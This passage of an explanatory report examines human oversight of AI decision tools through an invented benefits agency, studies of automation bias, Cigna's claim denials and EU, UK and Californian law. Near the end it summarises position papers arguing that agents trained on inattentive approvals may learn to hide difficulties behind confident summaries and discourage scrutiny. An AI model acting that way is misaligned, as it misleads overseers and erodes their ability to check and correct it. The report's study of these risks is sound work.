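An explanation should let the reviewer check the tool's reasoning. If the invented tool's explanation shows that it counted two wage payments in March, a caseworker can look for the second payment and find that the employer reported the same one twice.

Explanations often make a tool more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, as Romeo and Conti (2025) concluded in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. Some people take the explanation as a sign that the tool is trustworthy, and others use it as a shortcut. In a study of 92 radiologists, coloured maps showed which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The maps helped when the AI was right but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Changing the amount of detail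 doesn't reliably solve the problem, because complex explanations add to reviewers' workload and very simple ones can mislead them when the tool is wrong.

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when they make its answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A caseworker can check "two payments of £1,480 on 28 March" against a bank statement in seconds, but "earnings pattern: high importance" gives her little to check.

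An explanation may also change who the reviewer thinks is responsible. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000. Everyone received advice from an AI that was right half the time, and about half also saw which features of the car had influenced the advice. People who found the AI more transparent considered it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome. Both views were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer such switches, but the harmful associations outweighed this benefit.

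That experiment randomised only the explanations. Participants rated the AI after the task, so following it throughout may have led some to hold it more responsible. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which chance could explain in a sample of 200. The study gives a plausible account of how explanations backfire, but it doesn't establish that the ones it tested did.

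People may also pass up explanations they need. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes two lending experiments by the economist Alex Chan. In one, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the reasons. People who earned more when loans were repaid were especially likely to avoid explanations that might involve race or gender.

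In Chan's other experiment, an AI had labelled a loan high-risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason for the label. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew not to trust the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

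A caseworker could make the same mistake. Suppose she knows that a claimant's employer corrected a duplicate wage report. She can spot the tool's error only if she also learns that the tool counted both reports. The agency should put the tool's explanation next to the claimant's records, because she may not click a button to see it.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score estimates how likely each recommendation is to be right, so that the reviewer can spend her time on the doubtful ones. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, about 70% of the recommendations marked 70% should be right.

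The invented tool is right in 97% of cases with regular salaries but only 70% of cases with irregular earnings. If 7,400 of its monthly recommendations concern regular salaries, it makes about 220 errors there and about 780 in the other 2,600. The agency could display the scores in three ways:

| Score on the screen | Calibrated? | Effect on the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every file | Yes, on average | She can't tell which files to check |
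| 97% on regular salaries, 70% on irregular earnings | Yes, in each group | She knows where most errors are |
| 97% on every file | No, it is overconfident | She expects 3 errors in 100 irregular files when there are 30 |

If caseworkers used the scores in the second row to limit their 2,400 proper checks a month to files with irregular earnings, they would cover about 720 errors, compared with 240 if they picked files at random. The agency can test calibration with little work by grouping old recommendations by score and counting how many in each group were right. It should repeat the count for each kind of file and each group of claimants, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

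In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence is misplaced. They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles. In the study, a label counted as calibrated if it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round.

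| | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Right answers given up for each one kept, after wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Right advice rejected for each time accepted, when first wrong | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Automation bias (second row) was about three times as high with miscalibrated labels, but the loss from ignoring low-confidence advice was much larger. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer rejected about six corrections for every one they accepted.

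An agency should not expect to gain 20 points by calibrating its scores. A tool that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is still wrong in 30 of every 100 recommendations it marks as 70% likely to be right. In the experiment, though, the labels classed as calibrated always pointed to the right conclusion, which no real score can do. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with miscalibrated labels may have been harder to get right with help.

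The result is more useful as a warning, because people followed labels that were hardly informative overall. Each participant saw eight calibrated labels and seven miscalibrated ones. A developer's confidence score will probably influence caseworkers whether or not anyone has checked it, so if the agency can't check the score, it should leave it off the screen.

### First judgements and pauses

Cognitive forcing functions are steps meant to stop people from quickly accepting an answer, such as making them decide before they see the advice or making them wait. Medicine and aviation used similar steps, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before researchers applied them to AI.

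*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports the original experiment with AI advice. It analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants answer first, click to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

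| Picking the right ingredient | Advice shown at once | Forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%. This rough calculation suggests that being more cautious also led people to reject some good advice.

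Later tests are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the exercises reduced overreliance compared with the control group. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than in the control group.

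*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Romeo and Conti report a similar pattern in the meal experiment, where people who enjoy such thinking benefited more. Forcing may therefore be least effective for reviewers who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they need it most.

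A short pause may reduce overreliance if it comes when a person's trust is high. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave participants 30 questions with advice from a simulated AI. After each question, they told participants whether the advice had been right and asked how much they now trusted the AI. When a participant's trust rose above 8 out of 10, the program made them wait ten seconds before deciding on the next question, which reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. A benefits office could not easily copy this method, because caseworkers seldom learn whether the tool was right, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone.

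The invented agency's first trial already included a forcing function, because caseworkers recorded their own judgement before seeing the tool's. They still let 70% of wrong recommendations through.

### The case against friction

A 30-second pause on each of 10,000 recommendations would use 83 of the caseworkers' 800 hours a month, leaving 4.3 minutes for each case instead of 4.8. Asking caseworkers to make their own judgement first would take far more time if they take it seriously, because they have to work through the file before seeing the recommendation that was meant to save them that work.

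Friction also makes people more likely to quit. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an online experiment in which adults in Britain and the United States made everyday choices. Of those who answered without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to message a chatbot first and 65% of those whose chatbot encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. The median time rose from about six minutes to ten, partly because the chatbot was slow to reply. The chatbot that encouraged reflection was not reliably better than the ordinary one. In one scenario, it did less to stop people abandoning the better of two routes after a single unlucky journey.

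Caseworkers can't leave their jobs as easily as people can leave an online survey, but they can get past a compulsory text box by typing only a full stop. They may also prefer a less effective design. In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A manager who chooses a safeguard by asking staff which screen they like could therefore remove the one that works.

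For these reasons, it makes sense to save friction for cases where an error is likely or would do serious harm. The agency could require a first judgement only for irregular earnings, or only for demands above a certain sum.

### Second opinions

A second opinion can come from another caseworker, from another tool, or from the tool itself if the reviewer consults it after making her own decision. Hospitals often use AI in this last way, but Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) report in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians often rely on such systems too much or too little. According to Romeo and Conti, one possible reason is that a clinician may trust the AI's later advice too much after it agrees with her first view.

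Adding a second caseworker doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose two caseworkers independently review each of the invented agency's recommendations, and each performs as in the first trial, catching 30% of wrong recommendations and overturning 5% of right ones. The result depends on what the agency does when the two disagree.

| Rule, per 10,000 recommendations | Wrong ones caught | Right ones overturned | Errors left |
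|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker decides | 300 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Either of two caseworkers can overturn | 510 | 880 | 1,370 |
| Both must agree to overturn | 90 | 20 | 930 |
| A full check settles disagreements | 510 | 20 | 510 |

The second rule catches more wrong recommendations but makes the total worse. The last rule is by far the best, but it requires another 800 hours for the second review and about 425 hours for 20-minute checks of the 1,275 disagreements. Its result also depends on the full check always being right.

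The benefit of a second opinion depends on its being independent of the first. If both caseworkers see the same recommendation and the same faulty return from an employer, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A second tool trained on the same records may also repeat the first tool's mistakes. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first reviewer's decision, and preferably not the tool's recommendation either.

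### Training and warnings

Training helps most when it improves people's knowledge of the work itself. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 210 nurses and doctors in which those with wound-care training were less likely to agree with false AI advice about wounds. People who chose the training may have differed in other ways, but another study supports the same conclusion. In that study, non-experts relied less on an AI's wrong predictions about loans when they received information about lending.

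Teaching people about AI in general is a less dependable remedy. In an experiment with 9,000 people identifying aircraft, those who knew little about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to relying on it the right amount. A half-day introduction to AI could therefore make a wary caseworker more likely to rely on it too much.

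People's early experience with a tool strongly influences how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who first saw an AI's strengths later relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated it. A developer's demonstration will usually show the tool at its best, so the agency should have caseworkers practise on a mix of the tool's real successes and failures, and show them the correct answer after each one.

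The wording of warnings also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave participants in a medical task the percentage of wrong recommendations, framed as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk did more to protect people's decisions, so "wrong in one case out of ten" may work better than "90% accurate". In a study of 93 people choosing job candidates, those who learned about the system's possible errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. But a general warning doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, so it may produce only the wider doubt that raises errors from 1,150 to 1,300. It would be more useful to tell caseworkers that the tool fails on 30% of cases with irregular earnings.

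### Reminders of responsibility

A notice reading "You are responsible for this decision" is easy to add, and it should work by making reviewers expect to have to justify their choices. Matschak and colleagues propose such a reminder as a safeguard but did not test it. Their results make the effect plausible, since people who put more of the responsibility on the AI made more harmful switches.

In the study of job candidates, emphasising people's responsibility did not significantly increase how much they checked. Romeo and Conti conclude that the idea lacks empirical support and that designers should make checking easier instead. The experiment was small, so there could still be a modest benefit. But a reminder doesn't give a caseworker more time or evidence, and if she has 4.8 minutes for a check that takes 20, it may mainly make her easier to blame.

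### Evidence against the recommendation

A tool can also give reasons why its advice might be wrong. In other groups, Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI gave one or two such reasons when a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10. This reduced overreliance in those moments by 10 to 23% among lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Showing the reasons every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust who always saw them did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine the reasons less closely when they always appear.

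A language model can produce a reason to doubt any recommendation, right or wrong, but records can help a caseworker tell good advice from bad if they come from a source the tool didn't use. For example, if the tool reports two wage payments, a bank statement contradicts that finding when only one was made and supports it when both were.

People seem to want such evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people online to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They could open the two documents behind each verdict with one click, on the same screen. Participants overwhelmingly called these documents their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. In an earlier study that linked to outside sources, people opened any of them only 22% to 28% of the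 time. Neither finding proves that people catch more errors when the evidence is easy to reach, so the agency has to test that itself.

### The agency's second trial

The invented agency's second trial uses new files but keeps the first trial's size and share of seeded errors. Beside each recommendation, the screen now shows the strongest evidence against it, such as a bank statement line that doesn't fit the tool's finding, or a note that officials found none. The officials who look for this evidence don't know which recommendations are wrong. If they did, they might search harder in those files and unintentionally give the answer away.

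| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 320 of 400 (0.80) | 320 of 400 (0.80) |
| RSR | 120 of 300 (0.40) | 240 of 300 (0.80) |
| Right decisions after wrong advice | 120 of 400 (30%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Right decisions after right advice | 1,520 of 1,600 (95%) | 1,520 of 1,600 (95%) |
| Expected accuracy in the office | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Expected errors per month | 1,150 | 850 |

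The expected accuracy comes from the same calculation as before:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

The tool alone would make 1,000 errors a month. Caseworkers with the new screen would make 850, letting 400 wrong recommendations through and overturning 450 right ones. When they disagree with a wrong recommendation, they now follow it 20% of the time instead of 60%. They follow right recommendations as often as before, so they haven't just become more suspicious. The new screen didn't reduce errors in the 100 cases where the caseworker had independently made the same mistake as the tool, and the agency should find out why the evidence didn't help.

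These invented results are better than an agency should expect. The share of wrong recommendations that led to a wrong decision fell from 70% to 40%, a larger drop than the one from 64% to 48% in the meal experiment.

The agency can be confident that its caseworkers catch more errors than before, but not yet that they do better than the tool alone. Allowing for differences between caseworkers as in the first trial, the 60% catch rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the improvement from 30% is very unlikely to be chance. But the 91.5% accuracy has a margin of about 2.2 points, and the tool's 90% falls within that range (89.3% to 93.7%). If the tool improved until it was wrong in fewer than one case out of 13, the same caseworkers would make its results worse.

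Practice could explain part of the gain. If the same caseworkers took part in both trials, they may have learned to expect planted errors. The agency could check this by repeating the trial with the evidence shown on a random half of the files. It should also find the evidence in the trial the same way it will after launch. If experienced officials search for it in the trial but a cheaper program does so in the office, the trial will overstate the benefit.

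Finally, the agency has to count the time caseworkers spend reading the evidence. If this adds one minute to each case, it comes to 167 hours a month for 300 fewer errors, or about 33 minutes per error avoided. That may be worthwhile for the families who would otherwise receive false demands, but only if the agency provides the extra hours. The agency should also repeat the trial after a few months, because caseworkers may stop reading the evidence once they are used to seeing it on the screen.

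## Judging whether the human reviewer is a real check

With the new screen, the invented agency's caseworkers rejected 60% of wrong recommendations instead of 30%. An organisation chart would not show this difference, because it would put the caseworker in charge of the decision either way. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, a manager may formally approve an investment when the employee who gathered and analysed the figures has in practice already made the decision.

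Nicolai Foss applied this distinction to AI in a November 2026 essay on the "human in the loop", a person who must approve what an automated system does. The essay is quoted at length in Heil's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (2026). Foss drew on the Anthropic trial in which analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, although they had all the formal authority. He warned against expecting the same rate elsewhere, and was more interested in how an agent can influence a decision without formally making it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly argues that in research, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. The invented tool has this kind of influence because it picks the payments, summarizes the files and drafts the letters.

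### Three conditions and their tests

According to Foss, oversight requires expertise, independent judgement and effective authority. An assessor can test for all three. Expertise means knowing what would make a recommendation questionable. Independent judgement means considering alternatives instead of accepting the tool's framing. Effective authority means having the time, information and freedom to refuse.

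| Condition | Test | Result at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Give caseworkers files the tool gets wrong, without its recommendation | Right in 300 of 400 |
| Independence | Count how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice | 120 of 300 in the first trial, 240 of 300 in the second |
| Authority: time | Compare the time available with the time a proper check takes | 4.8 minutes for a 20-minute check |
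| Authority: freedom | Follow real refusals to see whether the demands stop and what happens to the caseworker | Not yet tested; a refusal takes ten extra minutes and a supervisor's signature |

The first two rows help explain what went wrong in the first trial. More training in the benefit rules would have done little to help in the 180 files where caseworkers found the right answer and then abandoned it.

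A reviewer who knows the work may still not notice when the tool gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. In the last block, physicians who formed their own view first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The sounds and images in that block also deliberately contradicted each other, so the task itself may have become harder, and few real tools fail so abruptly. Still, an agency shouldn't rely on its caseworkers to report that a tool has got worse.

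A reviewer can work hard and still not be independent. Foss writes that someone who adopts the agent's assumptions before examining the evidence "may provide little independent scrutiny." Heil saw something similar at a workshop, where people checked that an AI's answer had sources but not whether the sources were up to date. The agency can check its logs to see how often caseworkers open records that the tool didn't cite.

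A reviewer's freedom to refuse a recommendation depends on managers as well as on the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the principle that overriding the tool should not harm a reviewer's career when there is a target for the number of cases completed. The legal scholar Thomas Smith points to another pressure in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Some institutions demand reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. The invented agency does this too, and could make the burden more even by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

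### Testing the check after launch

A trial shows only how caseworkers behaved that day, so the agency needs a test it can repeat. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such a test for companies whose AI agents suggest consequential actions. The company plants flawed proposals and reports the share that staff override.

Suppose the agency plants five wrong recommendations a month among each caseworker's 250 files and removes them before any letter goes out. Reviewing the 200 planted files would take 16 of the 800 hours. If caseworkers caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points by a simple calculation, small enough to detect a fall to 40%.

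Five files are far too few to judge one person. A caseworker who catches 60% of errors on average has a 9% chance of catching at most one of the five, so in a typical month three or four of the 40 would do that badly by chance. Managers should use the result to judge the review process and tell staff in advance that planted files exist.

### How many cases a real check can cover

The agency's 40 caseworkers have 800 hours a month for reviews, enough to check 2,400 of the 10,000 recommendations (24%) properly. Checking all of them properly would take about 3,333 hours, or 167 caseworkers. If the present staff check all 10,000, the checks will be nominal.

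With nominal checks, 1,150 errors a month remained under the first trial's screen and 850 under the second's. If caseworkers properly checked 2,400 random cases and caught every error in them, 760 would remain. If they caught only 80% of the errors and also overturned 2% of the correct recommendations, about 850 would remain. Random selection would then do no better than the second screen, although that screen needs an extra 167 hours.

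The agency can do better by choosing which cases to check. As before, suppose the tool is wrong in 30% of the 2,600 cases with irregular earnings and 3% of the rest. Suppose also that 2,000 cases involve large sums, averaging £2,000, while the other 8,000 average £100, and that errors are equally common in both groups. The tool then makes about 1,000 errors a month, worth about £481,000. The table assumes that a proper check finds every error.

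| How the agency picks 2,400 cases | Errors found | Money at stake in those errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 240 | £115,000 |
| Largest sums first (by stakes) | 240 | £405,000 |
| Irregular earnings first (by uncertainty) | 720 | £346,000 |
| Highest expected loss first | 320 | £413,000 |

The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the sum. A large case with a regular salary has an expected loss of 3% of £2,000, or £60, so it ranks above a small case with irregular earnings, at 30% of £100, or £30. Ranking cases by expected loss protects the most money, but it misses 400 errors that selection by uncertainty would find. Many of those errors may be false demands for £100 against families who can't spare it, and the sum alone is a poor measure of their hardship. The agency therefore has to decide whether it cares more about the number of people wronged or the money involved.

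Selecting files by uncertainty also works only if the tool's errors are where the agency expects them. If a payroll company starts reporting regular salaries twice, caseworkers who check only irregular earnings will miss it. Random checks find few errors, but they can reveal this kind of change. The agency could reserve 200 of its 2,400 checks for randomly chosen files with regular salaries. It would expect about six errors among them, and 20 would be strong evidence that something had changed.

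*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the level of human review to the stakes. People should approve each decision that is above a certain value or affects vulnerable groups, handle exceptions among the other decisions, and review the system's overall results. The agency still has to decide what happens to the 7,600 cases that nobody checks properly. If the tool's letters go out anyway, the decisions about those families are effectively automated.

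### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. The system checked whether Cigna accepted the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, it flagged the claim, and a Cigna doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

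An average taken from computer records might miss work done before the final click, but the doctors' caseloads support the same conclusion. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had spent 160 hours a month on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

These reviewers were physicians, so they had expertise, but they lacked the other two conditions. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. Appeals would not have revealed most mistakes either, because the company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. One patient, himself a physician, had to appeal twice before an outside reviewer found his $350 blood test medically necessary, seven months after he took it.

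Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It declined to give further details. In court papers quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, it said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process.

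In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of one lawsuit against Cigna proceed. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) records that some plaintiffs could pursue claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links the ruling to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. In August 2026, the parties asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They were still gathering evidence, and the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other policyholders or whether the reviews were unlawful.

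### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that safeguards the person's interests. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision.

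In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide, for example, whether to grant a loan. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If SCHUFA's view had prevailed, applicants could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender may not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would deny having made a decision.

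The court did not set a percentage that counts as drawing strongly on a score. How often reviewers agree with the score would be a poor test, because careful and careless reviewers can agree with it equally often. An agency could better show that its caseworkers really decide by reporting how often they catch planted errors and providing records of the time and evidence they had.

British law now treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, permits more automated decisions than the EU rule but gives people rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports that a parliamentary human rights committee went further that September, saying that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee argued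 that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system hasn't simply shaped. Crick adds that the reviewer must have the power to act on that view in the time available. These requirements are close to Foss's conditions, although the committee's report is not binding law.

California's privacy regulations are more specific about what counts as human involvement. A person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to replace human decision-making in significant decisions will have extra duties to the people affected. Under a separate Californian law, in force since 2025, only qualified clinicians can make health insurers' judgements of medical necessity.

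Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. High-risk systems include tools that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

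Article 14 does not require overseers to catch a minimum share of errors. A developer might try to meet its automation bias requirement with a warning in the manual, although general warnings have not been very effective.

### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the functions the policies assign them. A flawed tool then looks acceptable because a human is present, and its developers and the officials who adopted it can shift responsibility to the person who signs. For example, a minister might refuse to let a tool that makes 1,000 errors a month send out demands, but agree if told that caseworkers will review each demand. In the invented agency's first trial, that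 review would have stopped only 300 of the 1,000 errors.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the tool at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. The invented agency's first trial would have failed this test. Its second trial would support the claim that caseworkers catch most wrong recommendations, but not yet that they do better than the tool alone.

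In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that oversight policies often fail but argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on how one person interacts with a system. At the agency, appeal results go to another department and never reach the caseworkers. A regular meeting between the two teams might improve oversight more than another on-screen warning. This gives the agency something to fix, but it doesn't answer Green's objection, because the agency would still have to show that the meetings worked.

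A more direct objection is that Green's test could delay a tool that is better than the process it replaces. The agency's caseworkers would get 75% of the same cases right on their own, compared with 88.5% in even the weaker of the two trials. That comparison belongs in the justification Green asks for, so the objection is a better argument for running a quick trial than for skipping it. Results also go out of date as the tool, the rules and the staff change, so the approval Green proposes before adoption has to be followed by repeated testing.

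### When the tool is an agent

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents may itself weaken human oversight. An agent chooses tools, changes files and exchanges messages faster than anyone can read the record. Its user approves its steps while trying to do her own work, and after many requests she stops paying close attention to what she approves. She also gets less practice at the work she needs to understand to spot a mistake.

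They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired users approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals may reward confident summaries that hide difficulties. Users would then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals would become a worse guide to whether the agent did the right thing.

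This position paper supports its argument with research on chatbots and older automation and with developers' accounts of their own work. It doesn't report a study that measured how many errors overseers caught over months, so the decline is a plausible prediction that deployers should test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for shorter reviews with unchanged approval rates, fewer disagreements, and fewer requests for information when the stakes rise. Each can have an innocent explanation, such as practice or a better tool, so missed planted errors are more direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their scores instead of their reviews.

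Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that users judge the results a search engine returns, but authorise the actions an agent takes. The second is that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first reason is convincing, but how fast people can adapt is an open question.

Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary, but argue that no interface can fully make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of the right skills. The Cigna case supports them, since a clearer screen would hardly have helped doctors who had only seconds to review each claim.

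In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) respond to the claim that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes future advances, while current rules require oversight now. They add that if developers align systems using the preferences of inattentive users, the systems may learn to discourage scrutiny. Approving each step isn't the only way to oversee an agent. The paper also discusses steering agents and auditing their work afterwards.

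### Removing a reviewer who adds nothing

At the first trial's rates, the tool would make 1,000 errors a month on its own and 1,150 with caseworkers. Removing the caseworkers would prevent 150 errors a month, free 800 hours and end the pretence of a human check. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues for removing reviewers more generally, because people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow the AI's advice less just when it would help them most. He says decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the advice. The clinicians who rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it show that this weakness is real.

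The argument is weaker when the reviewer can learn something that the tool doesn't know, for example by phoning the claimant, because a commitment to defer would require her to ignore it. The benefit of removing the reviewer also depends on the tool staying accurate. If a rule change made it wrong in more than one case out of seven, even the caseworkers from the first trial would improve on it, but by then they might have moved to other jobs. Smith adds that deferring to a better adviser can be rational every time and still, over a career, erode the abilities that human control depends on.

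Foss doesn't want human involvement everywhere either. The agency could stop asking caseworkers to approve recommendations to leave a payment alone, apart from a random sample, and have them spend the hours saved on checking proposed demands. If the tool proposed no more than about 2,400 demands a month, caseworkers could give nearly every one a proper 20-minute check. If it proposed 5,000, the agency would have to hire more caseworkers or send fewer demands.

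## Assigning responsibility before anything fails

Even with the improved screen from the second trial, the invented agency's caseworkers would let about 400 wrong recommendations through each month, and some of these would become demands for money from families who owe nothing. The agency should decide before launch who will answer for such errors, because once a family has complained, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

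### How responsibility gets lost

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that reliance on computers was eroding accountability, and described four barriers to restoring it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies these barriers to machine learning. It argues that professions, managers and lawmakers have made a good deal of progress since 1996, but that more work remains.

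Nissenbaum called one barrier the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say what any one of them should answer for. Her example was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes six known accidents in which it gave patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Several programmers and executives had helped develop the machine, which obscured each person's responsibility. A false demand at the agency could likewise involve an employer's payroll clerk, the developer's engineers, the official who bought the tool, the manager who set the caseload and the caseworker who signed.

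Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as normal, which lets developers dismiss errors. All software has bugs, but that doesn't excuse an error that a simple test would have caught. If the invented developer tells the agency that every tool makes mistakes, the agency can still ask which mistakes the developer already knew about.

People also blame the computer itself, but a computer can't apologise to the family or pay back the money, even if "the system decided" sounds like an answer. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where a company profits from its software but disclaims responsibility for what the software does, often in terms that customers accept with a click. The developer's description of its tool as "advisory only" could also serve as a disclaimer.

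### Causing, being to blame, explaining and repairing

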